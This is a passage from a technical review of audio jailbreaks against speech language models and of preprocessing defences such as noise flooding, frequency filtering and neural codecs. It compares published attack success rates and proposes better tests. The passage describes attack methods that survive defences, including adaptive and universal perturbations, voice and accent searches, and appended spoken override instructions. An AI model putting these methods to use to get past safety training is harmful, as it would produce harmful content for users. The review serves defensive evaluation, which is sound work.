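| S-Mistral-FT, pre-trained | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Even the quietest noise stopped most of the attacks. With louder noise, at 24 dB, between 0% and 2.5% of attacks succeeded, although two models had slightly higher rates than at 30 dB. Those differences amount to a few clips, and the judge was not accurate enough to show whether they were real. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was somewhat above 80% on 100 answers that the authors had labelled by hand.

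Some of the remaining harmful answers may not have been caused by the attack. The team also added random noise to clips with no perturbation, three times each, and counted a clip as broken if any of the three answers was harmful. For S-Mistral-FT, noise at 60 dB broke 5.0% of these clips, close to the 5.8% in the table. For the pre-trained S-FlanT5, it broke 2.8%, compared with 8.1% in the table, so the perturbation probably survived in some of that model's clips.

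The results were worse on SpeechGPT, a public model that the team had not trained. It handled only 158 of the 360 clips safely before any noise was added. Random noise broke 20.3% of those at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB, again counting a clip as broken if any of three tries succeeded. Perturbations transferred from the team's own models broke fewer, 6.3% and 10.4%, but apparently had only one try per clip. If the three random-noise tries were independent, a 22% rate would mean about 8% per try, which is similar to the rates for transferred perturbations.

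The noise itself may not have caused these failures. Noise at 30 dB is much louder than noise at 60 dB, yet the two did about equally well. SpeechGPT's refusals may have been so fragile that any disturbance could change them, or its answers may have varied from one run to the next. Running the plain clips three times without noise would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such control. Until someone runs it on a given model, a defender can't assume that adding heavy noise to plain harmful requests is safe.

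The attackers in the table did not know about the defensive noise. An attacker who knew about it succeeded far more often, using a louder perturbation. The defensive noise also made the models less helpful.

### Did the noise drown the perturbation?

Peri and colleagues' explanation that the noise drowns out the perturbation is hard to believe at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB, because the perturbations, at 62 to 68 dB, were only 2 to 8 dB quieter than the noise.

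A five-second clip at 16 kHz can be treated as a point with 80,000 coordinates, one for each sample. If the perturbation has a typical size of a in each sample, it moves the point a distance of √80,000 × a, or about 283a, in one direction. Noise that is 8 dB louder than the perturbation has a typical size of 2.5a per sample, but its direction is random. Its component along the perturbation's direction is typically only about 2.5a, or 1% of 283a, so about 99% of the perturbation's displacement remains after the noise is added.

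The noise mostly moves the clip in directions the attacker did not prepare for. This is enough to stop the attack if the model gives a harmful answer only in a narrow region around the attacked clip. That is plausible because the team stopped the search at the first success, which would tend to leave the clip near the edge of such a region. The calculation is only rough, because the encoder works from a spectrogram, where noise may do more damage than its size in the waveform suggests.

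Other results in the same paper also suggest that the perturbations are fragile. A perturbation computed on one model jailbroke another only about 10% of the time on average. When the team applied perturbations to a different question, trying ten for each, at least one of the ten worked on 5% to 8% of clips. Perturbations that stop working when the question changes are probably easy to disrupt with noise too.

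This matters to a defender because attackers can make their perturbations less fragile. Noise loud enough to cover a perturbation would work however the attacker had computed it. But if the noise works only by moving the clip out of the narrow region where the attack succeeds, it will stop working once an attacker searches for a wider region. The smoothing theorem does not help at this noise level either. With noise at 60 dB, its guarantee would cover only perturbations about 95 dB below one second of speech, which is about 30 dB fainter than these.

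### What happens when one frequency band is missing

Chen, Kim and colleagues (October 2026), a different group from the one behind AUDIOJAILBREAK, also studied fragility, breaking an optimised perturbation down by frequency in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* They attacked Qwen2-Audio with AdvWave-P, which spreads a perturbation over the whole recording, using 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice. The plain requests drew harmful answers 0.8% of the time and the attacked ones 76.7%. Hand-checking suggested that the judge missed some harmful answers and that the true rate under attack was nearer 87%.

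They then divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech intact. Removing any single band cut attack success to between 5% and 29%. Removing the highest band had the largest effect, but that band also held the most energy, and energy alone predicted the ranking of the bands' effects almost perfectly. When they redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one of them cut attack success to between 7% and 16%. These results show little sign of a special frequency that a defender could target.

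The attack still succeeded 75% to 79% of the time when the whole perturbation was turned down by enough to remove as much energy as cutting out a frequency band would. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because turning the perturbation down changes the waveform four to seven times less than cutting out a band does. Still, the attack seems to depend more on the perturbation's complete pattern than on its loudness.

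Some perturbations failed even with no defence in place. The team computed two further sets, one quieter and one louder. The quieter set succeeded on 84% of prompts during the search, but on 32% when the team ran the model on it again from a fresh start. The louder set's rate fell from 76% to 40%. The team has not found the cause of these drops.

A filter that removes one band of the perturbation also removes the speech in that band. Removing the lowest band could take away the voice's fundamental pitch. Removing the highest would presumably harm the speech less, because that band starts above 5 kHz, where traditional telephone speech has no content. The team did not measure how Qwen2-Audio handles filtered speech, for either harmful or ordinary requests, and does not recommend the filter as a defence.

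An attacker who knew about the filter could also compute a new perturbation within the frequencies that remain. In a small test on 20 requests, perturbations confined to a random half or so of the frequency components succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the full range. The success rate fell sharply only under much tighter limits, to 0% and 25% in two single bands and 40% in both bands together. If this holds more widely, a filter would have to remove a large part of the speech to greatly reduce the success rate of an attacker who expected it.

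So far the evidence comes from one attack on one model. The team also tried LLaMA-Omni, but it answered 41% of the plain harmful requests and 61% of the attacked ones, a gap too small to show the effect of a missing band.

### When the attacker wants something easier

Chen and colleagues tested AAC compression, MP3 compression and white noise as defences against their own AUDIOJAILBREAK attacks, and found much weaker protection than Peri and colleagues had reported. They considered two attackers. The first controls the whole prompt and wants a detailed answer to a harmful request. Every defence reduced this attacker's success, and noise reduced it most, but over 20% of attacks still worked by the more generous of the paper's two measures. The second attacker can only append a sound to a legitimate user's question. Over 90% of these attacks worked by both measures, whichever defence was used.

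The second figure comes from experiments in which the user asked an ordinary question and the attacker wanted the reply to be one fixed sentence, a refusal containing a swear word. It does not mean that 90% of harmful requests drew harmful answers. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this attack is easier than drawing out a harmful answer. First, the search has a single short target instead of a long answer that must fit a particular request. Second, safety training teaches models to refuse requests for things like bomb-making instructions, but it rarely covers a harmless question followed by a demand for a rude reply.

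The same difference appeared without any preprocessing when they transferred their attacks to GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial model from OpenAI. The attacker with full control of the prompt never succeeded, while the one who appended a sound succeeded in 13% to 34% of cases, depending on the model used to compute the sound.

Chen and colleagues say attacks survived the defences because a model that generates language has a very large range of inputs and outputs, so even a weakened perturbation can still change the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Peri and colleagues' models also generate free text, and almost no attacks on them succeeded after noise was added at 24 dB. The strength of the perturbations and the effort behind them probably matter more.

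Chen and colleagues give a further explanation for the appended sounds, and it seems stronger. In the basic version, the sound contains a spoken instruction to ignore what came before and give the fixed reply. Some of these recordings worked without any perturbation. Compression and mild noise preserve spoken words, so they would not be expected to stop an attack that can work through the words alone. The appended perturbation also had no size limit, unlike one that has to stay faint beneath the speech.

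Attackers can make perturbations more robust without knowing which defence will be used. Chen and colleagues found that an appended sound optimised against one user's question almost never worked on other questions, but one optimised against several questions at once worked on at least 73% of new ones on the model Qwen-Audio. They did not separately test whether these more robust sounds survive noise better, but the optimisation had already favoured perturbations that keep working when the rest of the recording changes.

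## Experiments on speed changes, music and other ordinary edits

Anyone with audio software can slow a recording down, shift its pitch or add crowd noise. In published tests, such edits sometimes lower the attack success rate and sometimes raise it above 50%. The result depends mostly on the model and on whether the experiment counts a single edited recording or the most successful of many.

### One edit at a time

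*Jailbreak-AudioBench* reports results separately for each edit. It converted 2,497 openly harmful requests to synthetic speech, made 20 edited versions of each, and played every version once to eight open models. An answer counted as a success if it was longer than 50 words and a safety classifier judged it harmful. GPT-4o-Audio was tested on a much smaller sample, in which one recording changes the success rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

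The table gives the attack success rate on plain speech, in percent, then the change in percentage points for some of the edits. The accent column gives the range across imitations of three celebrities.

| Model | Plain | Slower | Faster | Crowd noise | White noise | Accents | Laughing | Screaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | +2.8 | −2.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −9.5 to −7.8 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
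| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −6.5 | −0.4 | −4.8 to −3.2 | −4.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −4.4 | +1.1 | −7.7 | −4.6 | −5.3 to −4.0 | −4.4 | −3.7 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | +13.3 | +14.3 | +16.1 | +7.0 | −5.9 to +12.8 | +2.8 | +18.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | +16.8 | −22.9 | +27.6 | +22.3 | +12.4 to +20.1 | +23.2 | +20.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +2.2 | −0.5 | +4.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 to +2.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
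| R1-AQA | 12.6 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 | +1.2 | +0.3 to +3.3 | −1.6 | +5.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | +1.6 | −2.2 | +1.9 | −4.3 | +0.8 to +7.9 | −6.8 | −8.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 to +1.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With about 2,500 requests, chance alone could produce a change of a point or two.

Speeding speech up hardly helped the attacker, although speed normalisation would mostly have to undo this edit. SALMONN-13B's rate fell from 31.3% to 8.4%, and no model's rate rose by more than 2 points except SALMONN-7B's, which had a reported rise of 14.3 points. The plus sign on that figure may be a misprint, because the same edit lowered SALMONN-7B's rate by 4.2 points on a second set of 2,203 less explicit requests. Every other edit that changed its rate on explicit requests by more than 3 points moved the rates on both sets in the same direction. Slowing speech down had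 a clearer effect, but only on the two SALMONN models.

A defender can't assume that restoring edited audio always lowers the attack success rate. Crowd noise raised SALMONN-13B's rate from 31% to 59% but lowered Qwen2-Audio's from 17% to 9%. A perfect denoiser would return both models to their rates on unedited speech, which would make SALMONN-13B safer but Qwen2-Audio less safe. Slowing fast speech back down would likewise raise SALMONN-13B's rate from 8% to 31%. However, the scoring does not separate refusals from confused replies, so some of the protection from these edits may be worthless.

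White noise, which noise flooding also adds, raised SALMONN-13B's rate to 54%, so flooding that model with similar noise would have helped the attacker. It barely changed SpeechGPT's rate. Peri and colleagues left open why random noise made SpeechGPT respond unsafely to about a fifth of the clips it had handled safely. If noise doesn't raise SpeechGPT's average rate, many of those failures probably came from answers that vary from one run to the next. The requests and perhaps the noise levels differed between the two experiments, so this comparison only partly substitutes for the missing control.

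Pitch shifts had equally mixed effects. The largest upward shift raised the jailbreak success rate by 24 percentage points on SALMONN-13B and 8 points on MiniCPM-o-2.6, but cut it from 14.1% to 0.5% on SpeechGPT.

The team found that the encoders' output grouped recordings by type of edit, but how long this grouping lasted varied by model. In Qwen2-Audio, recordings grouped by content from about the eighth layer, and by layer 31 the edited versions lay close to the plain ones. In SALMONN-7B, the grouping by edit persisted throughout. MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell in between. Qwen2-Audio therefore seems to do internally much of what a normalising step would do beforehand, while SALMONN-7B might benefit from such a step. The evidence is thin, since it consists of two-dimensional plots for three models, and such plots can distort distances.

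### Accent, emotion and language

Imitated accents raised the attack success rate on SALMONN-13B by 12 to 20 percentage points but lowered it on BLSP by 8 to 10. The effect of emotion was just as inconsistent across models. Screaming made attacks more successful on both SALMONN models but less successful on MiniCPM-o-2.6.

On Qwen2-Audio, screaming lowered attack success by 3.7 points, whereas the panicked delivery in Qian and Li's test raised it sharply. The two experiments used different requests and synthetic voices, as well as different deliveries. "Emotion" is probably too coarse a label to predict a model's response. The survey by Feng and colleagues also cites work in which moderately expressed emotion gave higher success rates, so an attacker may not need a dramatic performance.

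The same survey covers *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025), which found that spoken jailbreaks outperformed text-only ones across languages and accents, and that synthetic non-native accents succeeded more often than native ones. Preprocessing software can treat crowd noise as damage and try to repair it, but doing the same to non-native accents would alter the voices of many honest users.

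### The best of many edits

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one edit that works. Jailbreak-AudioBench tested 32 versions of each of 262 requests, combining accent or emotion with emphasis, speed and background noise, and counted a request as broken if any version worked. The success rate on Qwen2-Audio rose from 13.3% to 48.8%, even though almost every edit had lowered the rate when used alone. On SALMONN-7B it rose from 31.6% to 85.1%, and on GPT-4o-Audio from 0.7% to 8.4%. Evidently an edit can make a model safer on most requests and still break a few that plain speech did not.

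In this comparison, the edited requests got 32 attempts and the plain ones only one, so repeated attempts could explain some of the rise.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, a separate work from AUDIOJAILBREAK, searched for effective combinations of edits instead of trying a fixed set. Their benchmark, AJailBench, starts from 1,495 written jailbreaks read aloud by synthetic voices in British, American, Australian and Indian accents. The search selects from seven types of edit and adjusts their strength to find the answers that least resemble a stock refusal. To keep the request recognisable, the team transcribed samples edited at different strengths, scored each transcript's similarity to the original text, and used human ratings to set the limit. None of the seven models tested was robust across all kinds of harm, and small edits within the limit made them less robust.

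The edits that AJailBench finds by search fall between ordinary edits and optimised perturbations, because they are standard edits but are chosen using the model's answers. Its requests are also worded as jailbreaks, so the model would still receive a working text jailbreak even if preprocessing restored the audio perfectly. Filtering could fully undo one of the seven edits, the addition of a tone outside the range of human hearing.

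*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which used 159 harmful requests that people had recorded. Each try randomly combined changes in speed, pitch and volume with added speech, noise and music. Within 7,200 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% to Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% to OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime and 87% to DiVA, an open model. The team checked apparent successes by hand, which matters because an automatic judge has many chances to mistake a failure for a success over thousands of tries.

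They also ran a control that Jailbreak-AudioBench's comparison lacks, sending the same unedited recording 500 times. Over 500 tries, edited recordings got GPT-4o to comply with 3 times as many harmful requests as the control did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 4.75 times as many. So the edits contribute, but part of the success comes from repeated attempts.

The attack success rate (written S here) followed a power law in the number of tries N:

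−log S = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted for each model. A law fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the audio results at 7,200 tries to within 2.5 percentage points on average. The formula also gives a rough idea of how much a partial defence helps. If b is 0.3 and a defence doubles a, an attack that succeeded on 50% of requests now succeeds on 25%, because doubling the logarithm squares the rate. But the attacker can return to 50% by making 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many tries. The defence may therefore be useful against someone with 20 tries, but it only delays someone running a script unless the service also limits attempts.

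Recordings that had succeeded once usually failed when replayed. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful recording another 100 times at temperature 1, a setting at which the model's wording varies from run to run. On average, they got a harmful answer only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for text. At that rate, if a tester collects 100 recordings that worked and passes them through a filter that does nothing, about 85 will fail. To measure a filter's effect, the tester has to replay the same recordings without it and compare the two rates.

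Lowering the temperature to 0, where the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same input, reduced the attack's success more on audio than on text or images. The team suggests that providers may already filter incoming audio heavily, which would weaken the edits and make the attack depend more on randomness in the model's replies. This is a guess, but if it is right, such filtering didn't stop the attack at temperature 1.

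### Changing the voice beats changing the signal

Feng and colleagues ran two repeated-sampling searches on the same 100 harmful requests. The signal search varied tempo, pitch, loudness, filtering, noise, echo, codec conversion and added silence. The voice search used synthetic speech to deliver the request in different languages, accents, emotions, ages, genders and speaking rates. The attacker had 20 versions of each request, always including the plain recording. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

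| Model | Plain speech | Signal search | Voice search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 62 | 55 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 3 | 44 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 37 | 60 |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7 | 34 | 59 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2 | 13 | 53 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6 | 24 | 53 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 40 | 66 |
| Average | 7.1 | 22.3 | 45.8 |

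The models always chose their most likely next word, so sending the unedited recording 20 times should have given much the same answer each time. The edits therefore account for almost all of the rise from 7.1% to 22.3%.

Half the models account for most of that rise. On DeSTA2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni, the signal search succeeded on at most 3% of requests, so a defence that undid signal edits could have prevented almost no jailbreaks. The voice search succeeded on 24% to 44% of requests on the same three models, and it did better than the signal search on every model except Audio Flamingo 3.

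If a defender undid every signal edit, the signal search would return to the 7.1% for plain speech, but an attacker could still switch to the voice search. Preprocessing could lower the 7.1% only by changing how the model responds to ordinary speech, as white noise seems to do for Qwen2-Audio, or by making the request hard to understand.

Preprocessing might partly counter the voice search, since speaking rate was one of its six factors and speed normalisation could act on that. But the successful recordings were spread over many languages, accents and emotions, and no single factor explained them. Feng and colleagues caution that these counts don't show which factor mattered, because they never varied one at a time. Translation may account for a large share of the successes, and correcting a recording's speed, pitch and background would still leave a Korean request in Korean.

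All the speech in this comparison was synthetic, and none of the ten models was a closed commercial system.

### Noise and smoothing on edited speech

*GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a new optimised attack, but one of its side experiments is the closest thing to a direct test of preprocessing against ordinary edits. The experiment applied Gaussian noise and local smoothing to recordings attacked in three ways: with a single random mixture of ordinary edits in the style of Best-of-N, with a single random combination of ordinary edits from Jailbreak-AudioBench, or with GRM's optimised perturbation. The figures are attack success rates in percent, apparently on Qwen2-Audio, where plain requests succeeded 19.2% of the time.

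| Attack | No defence | Gaussian noise | Local smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random Best-of-N mixture | 48.1 | 56.7 | 47.1 |
| One random Jailbreak-AudioBench combination | 49.0 | 62.5 | 51.9 |
| GRM's optimised perturbation | 92.3 | 91.4 | 56.7 |

Neither defence clearly helped against edited speech, and noise seems to have made the edited speech more effective. Across the 104 test recordings, noise added 9 successful jailbreaks in the first row and 14 in the second. The first increase could easily be chance, and the second is borderline. The smoothing results differ from the undefended ones by only one and three recordings.

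Wang and colleagues suggest that the edits leave harsh or abrupt artefacts, and that noise or smoothing makes the recording more effective by partly covering these up. They cite the edited speech's very low scores on a standard intelligibility measure. However, that measure compares a recording with the original moment by moment, so a change of speed lowers the score even when every word is clear. Word error rate, a better guide, was 48% for the Best-of-N mixtures and 11% for the Jailbreak-AudioBench combinations. Noise helped the clearer recordings more, but if it worked only by covering up artefacts, it should have helped the less clear ones more.

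The added noise could also be acting as another edit. In a separate test, random noise without any optimisation raised the success rate of plain requests from 19.2% to 21.2%, a difference of only two recordings. But the team added that noise to selected frequency bands of the spectrogram, and they report no figures for plain requests under the two defences in the table, so it's hard to say whether noise restored the request or disturbed the model.

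The success rates for edited speech may also be somewhat too high. Of 20 answers to Best-of-N recordings, the automatic judge counted 10 as harmful, while three people counted an average of 7.7. A written prompt accompanied the attacks and told the model to open with agreement and give detailed steps, and audio preprocessing does not affect written text.

Peri and colleagues stopped other perturbations with faint noise, but the optimised perturbation lost only one success in 96 when noise was added. Wang and colleagues had trained this single perturbation to work on many recordings, which probably made it less dependent on fine detail. Smoothing was more effective than noise, perhaps because it blurred the differences between neighbouring frequency bands, but more than half the attacks still worked.

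### Remedies that lack a test

No published experiment appears to have tested speed normalisation or music removal against spoken jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues list only added Gaussian noise in their survey of defences that purify audio. The evidence for the other remedies is therefore indirect, and it is stronger for some than for others.

The case for normalising speed is weak. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, fast speech rarely made jailbreaks more successful, and slow speech did so mainly on two older models. Normalising speed might help more against an attacker who tries many edited versions of a request, because it would merge versions that differ only in speed. But nobody has measured how many of the successful recordings in such attacks depended on speed.

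Three studies leave it unclear how much music by itself helps an attacker, so the benefit of removing it is hard to estimate. Hughes and colleagues mixed music with five other edits. Jailbreak-AudioBench's background sounds were a crowd, machinery and white noise, and Feng and colleagues left music out of their signal search.

Pitch normalisation would shift every voice towards a standard pitch. It might help defend SALMONN-13B and MiniCPM-o-2.6, where raising the pitch made jailbreaks more successful, but it appears to be untested. It would change the voice of every user whose natural pitch is far from the standard, including most children.

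Researchers have tested speech enhancement, which suppresses noise and echo, with speech recognisers, but apparently not against jailbreaks that use ordinary edits. Judging by the crowd-noise results, a good enhancer could lower jailbreak success on SALMONN-13B by up to 28 points but raise it on Qwen2-Audio by up to 8.

Transcription and resynthesis has the best indirect support. Feng and colleagues ran the recogniser Whisper on a sample of their signal edits and found an average word error rate of only 1.9%, so resynthesis should remove nearly everything the signal search added. Resynthesis also replaces the original voice, which makes it the only remedy here that would remove much of what the voice search added. It would not change the language unless the system also translated. At best, the rate for English requests would return to the rate for plain speech. This remedy too seems to lack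 a direct test against ordinary edits.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need four versions of each request: the plain recording x, the edited recording T(x), the restored recording g(T(x)), and g(x), where T is the edit and g is the software that tries to undo it. The test should include g(x), the plain recording passed through that software, because the software itself could change how a model responds.

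If the edit raises the attack success rate S, the share of that rise that the defence removes is

recovery = (S_edited − S_restored) / (S_edited − S_plain)

Suppose the attack success rate was 22.3% for edited speech and 7.1% for plain speech, as in Feng and colleagues' signal search, and restoration lowered the edited rate to 12%. Restoration would have removed 10.3 of the 15.2 points that editing added, a recovery of 68%. A recovery of 100% means restored speech is as safe as plain speech, and a negative value means restoration helped the attacker. The ratio is useless for a model such as Qwen3-Omni, where the edited and plain rates differ by one point, so the raw rates need reporting too.

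To help explain a failure, the tester could also slow one copy by the true factor and another by the factor that the software estimated. The difference between the results shows how much harm the estimation error caused. Any harm that remains with the true factor comes from lost sound or from the processing itself. For music, the tester could similarly compare the separated voice with the original voice track, which they have because they added the music.

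The tester should choose the edited recordings before seeing which ones work, to avoid the replay problem. The tester should then run a repeated-sampling test in which every try passes through the defence. If the defence makes many versions alike, this test could reveal a benefit that doesn't show up with single recordings. It could also show that a modest gain disappears after 20 tries.

The tester should also run harmless requests in the same four versions and record refusals, word error rate and whether each answer addressed the question. Some of these requests should come from people who naturally talk fast, have high voices or have a radio playing in the background.

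Telling 22.3% from 12% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 200 harmful requests per version on one model, or fewer if the analysis compares versions of the same request. Jailbreak-AudioBench already has plain and edited recordings of 2,497 explicit requests. To test its speed, pitch and noise edits, the experiment would only need to add the restored versions and the harmless requests.

### Restoring a copy for a transcript filter

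A filter that checks a transcript needs a different test. AUDIOJAILBREAK found that speeding up speech lowered a moderation score, which rates how harmful a text appears, to nearly zero. This was presumably because the recogniser garbled the words.

Speed normalisation looks more promising when applied only to the filter's copy of the audio than when applied to the model's. On models such as SALMONN-13B, where fast speech lowered attack success, slowing the model's copy could raise it again. Slowing only the filter's copy avoids this because the model still receives the fast audio.

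How much restoration helps depends on the strength of the edit. At the 1.9% word error rate that Feng and colleagues measured, a filter would already have nearly the whole request, so restoration could add little. Wang and colleagues' Best-of-N mixtures produced word error rates of 48% on Qwen2-Audio and 98% on Qwen2.5-Omni, which leaves far more to recover. Those two rates come from asking the speech language models to transcribe the audio, and a dedicated recogniser might do better.

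A tester could check this without a speech language model by transcribing the plain, sped-up and restored recordings and comparing their word error rates and moderation scores. The same comparison on harmless speech would show how often bad restoration causes a false alarm. Published results do not seem to include moderation scores after restoration. A high score would show only that restoration had made the request legible to the filter again. The filter could still miss a harmful request made in another language or inside a story.

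## Tests against attackers who expect the defence, and over real channels

In most of the tests so far, the attacker prepared a recording against a model without preprocessing, and the defender added preprocessing afterwards. An attacker who expects the preprocessing can prepare the recording against the model with preprocessing already in place.

### Why an unaware attacker makes a defence look strong

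Let f be the model and g the preprocessing, as before. An unaware attacker searches for a perturbation δ that makes f(x + δ) harmful, and the defender checks whether f(g(x + δ)) is harmful too. Many of the perturbations fail once g is applied, because the search didn't favour ones that survive it. An aware attacker searches for a δ that makes f(g(x + δ)) harmful, treating g as the first layer of a slightly larger model.

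The defender wants to know whether any perturbation within the attacker's means gets past the defence. A test with an attacker unaware of the defence tries only one perturbation per recording, chosen for a different system, so another might work even if that one fails. Chance variation aside, the measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. This also applies to a test with an aware attacker, because somebody may later search more skilfully.

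In the frequency-band experiment on Qwen2-Audio, removing a single band stopped most perturbations made by an attacker unaware of the defence. But most perturbations confined from the start to about half the frequency components still worked.

Random transformations are harder to allow for, because the attacker can't know which noise the defender will draw. The attacker can still look for a perturbation that works under most draws, but it usually has to be louder or takes longer to find. Keeping the transformation g secret probably adds only modest protection, because the number of common filters and audio formats is limited and an attacker can prepare for several at once.

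### Noise flooding when the attacker plans for it

Peri and colleagues ran one adaptive test of noise flooding, on their pre-trained S-FlanT5 model with noise at 24 dB. An attacker who took the noise into account succeeded on 68.2% of clips, compared with 2.5% for an attacker who didn't expect it and 90.9% when there was no defence.

Both searches could run for at most 100 rounds of adjustment, although the attacker facing noise made larger adjustments in each round. After 50 rounds, about 60% of attacks had succeeded against the defended model and about 80% against the undefended one. So the defence slowed the attacker, but much less than one would expect from the 2.5% figure.

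It also forced the attacker to use a louder perturbation. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 60 dB to 10 dB, meaning the perturbation's amplitude rose by a factor of about 316, to roughly a third of the speech's. This was about five times the amplitude of the defensive noise, which was therefore too quiet to mask it.

The extra loudness would make it much harder for a third party to play the sound near a legitimate user without being noticed. But someone trying to jailbreak their own assistant doesn't need to hide the sound, so for them the defence mainly increases the computing time an attack takes.

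The 68.2% could be too high or too low. Peri and colleagues point out that an attacker with more than 100 iterations might do better. But their searches stopped at the first harmful answer, which could have come from a lucky draw of the random noise, and the appendix describing the test doesn't say whether the successful clips kept working under fresh noise. The test also covered only one model and one noise level, so it is better evidence that the protection shrinks than of how much remains.

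### Three grades of attacker against a neural codec

Prescott and colleagues examined adaptation in much more detail. They put three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and varied the depth from 2 to 32 codebooks. The attackers wanted to cause as many transcription errors as possible, so here a high word error rate means a successful attack. All of them could read the recogniser's weights, but they differed in how they dealt with the codec:

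- The unaware attacker computed the perturbation against the recogniser alone.
- The half-adaptive attacker passed every trial through the codec, but treated the codec as if it returned the audio unchanged when working out how to adjust the perturbation.
- The quantisation-aware attacker used a gradual approximation of the codec's rounding during the search, so that small adjustments had a measurable effect. The final test still used the real codec.

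The half-adaptive method is a standard way to test defences that block gradients, but it ignores which codebook entries the codec chooses, and that choice determines the codec's output.

The table gives Whisper's word error rate in percent. The percentages in the headings are the maximum change the attacker could make to any sample, relative to full scale. EnCodec and DAC used 6 codebooks and Mimi used 32, which put all three at about the same bitrate as Opus, a codec common in internet calls. MP3 ran at nearly twice that bitrate, the lowest it allows. The top row shows the ordinary attack in every column because, without a codec, the attacker has nothing to adapt to.

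| Preprocessing | Unaware, 0.1% | Half-adaptive, 0.5% | Half-adaptive, 1% | Half-adaptive, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 76.8 | 82.1 | 95.5 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 104.7 | 107.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 7.1 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 16.1 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 23.2 |

Rates above 100% are possible because inserted words count as errors.

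Against an attacker unaware of the defence, the neural codecs removed most of the damage and beat both MP3 and Opus. For wav2vec 2.0, which the attack affected less, MP3 and Opus raised the word error rate under attack from 10.1% without preprocessing to 17.5% and 16.7% respectively. Compression this heavy presumably caused more errors than the perturbation did. The neural codecs lowered the rate to between 5.2% and 6.3%.

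Neural codecs with an intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest word error rate, so a defender who ran no further tests would choose one of these.

The codecs look even better in the half-adaptive results, which is suspicious. When the attacker knew about EnCodec and could make changes five times as large, Whisper's word error rate fell from 10.5% to 7.1%. Neither advantage should weaken an attack, because the attacker can ignore what it knows about the defence and can still use smaller perturbations. The adaptive test covered only 500 of the original 1,000 recordings, but the same drop appears with all three neural codecs. The most likely explanation is that the half-adaptive attacker searched poorly for perturbations.

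Prescott and colleagues reached that conclusion by tracking each search's progress towards its own goal. The half-adaptive search made little progress even with large perturbations, while the quantisation-aware search made much more. They therefore caution that the half-adaptive figures in the table record what that attack achieved and should not be read as the codecs' true robustness.

The quantisation-aware attacker caused considerably more errors at shallow and intermediate depths, where the codecs had looked most protective, and the advantage of intermediate depth largely disappeared. For many pairings of codec and recogniser, the word error rate now stayed level or fell as the number of codebooks rose, although DAC in front of Whisper was an exception. One plausible reason is that once the perturbation can survive a coarse codec, the coarseness only harms the speech. The best depth for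 a defender therefore depended on which attacker was used in the test.

Even this attacker was not the strongest possible. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for the approximation across all codecs and depths, and tuning the schedule to each combination might have caused more errors. The fixed schedule may also have suited some codecs better than others, so small differences under this attack are weak evidence that one codec defends better than another.

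Defenders can use two checks from this work. An attack that gets weaker when it has more knowledge or a looser limit is probably broken, and its results should not count in the defence's favour. When several attackers have tested the same defence, the most successful one gives the most realistic figure, even if the others sound more sophisticated.

### From wrong words to harmful answers

Making a recogniser produce errors is in some ways easier than jailbreaking a speech language model, because any wrong word counts as a success. A jailbreak has to keep the request understandable and make the model comply with it, so a word error rate of 25% through EnCodec doesn't mean that 25% of jailbreaks would get through.

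In another respect, the recogniser test is easier for the defender, because it averages over all the words in hundreds of recordings. A low rate could hide a few recordings on which the attack worked completely, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one of those.

Prescott and colleagues did not test attacks that aim for a particular transcript, leaving them to future work. Such attacks would be closer to a jailbreak of a cascaded model, where the attacker has to make the recogniser output specific words. Their tests are even further from a jailbreak of an end-to-end model, because that attack need not change a transcript at all. They also used only the small "base" versions of the recognisers and clean read English from one collection.

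The finding about the half-adaptive attacker should carry over from speech recognisers to speech language models, because the codec's rounding hides the gradient from the attacker in the same way whichever model comes next. A result showing that a neural codec stopped an adaptive jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker handled the rounding. The size of the protection doesn't carry over, and measuring it would require running the three attackers against a speech language model and judging its answers.

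### Compression that is already in the channel

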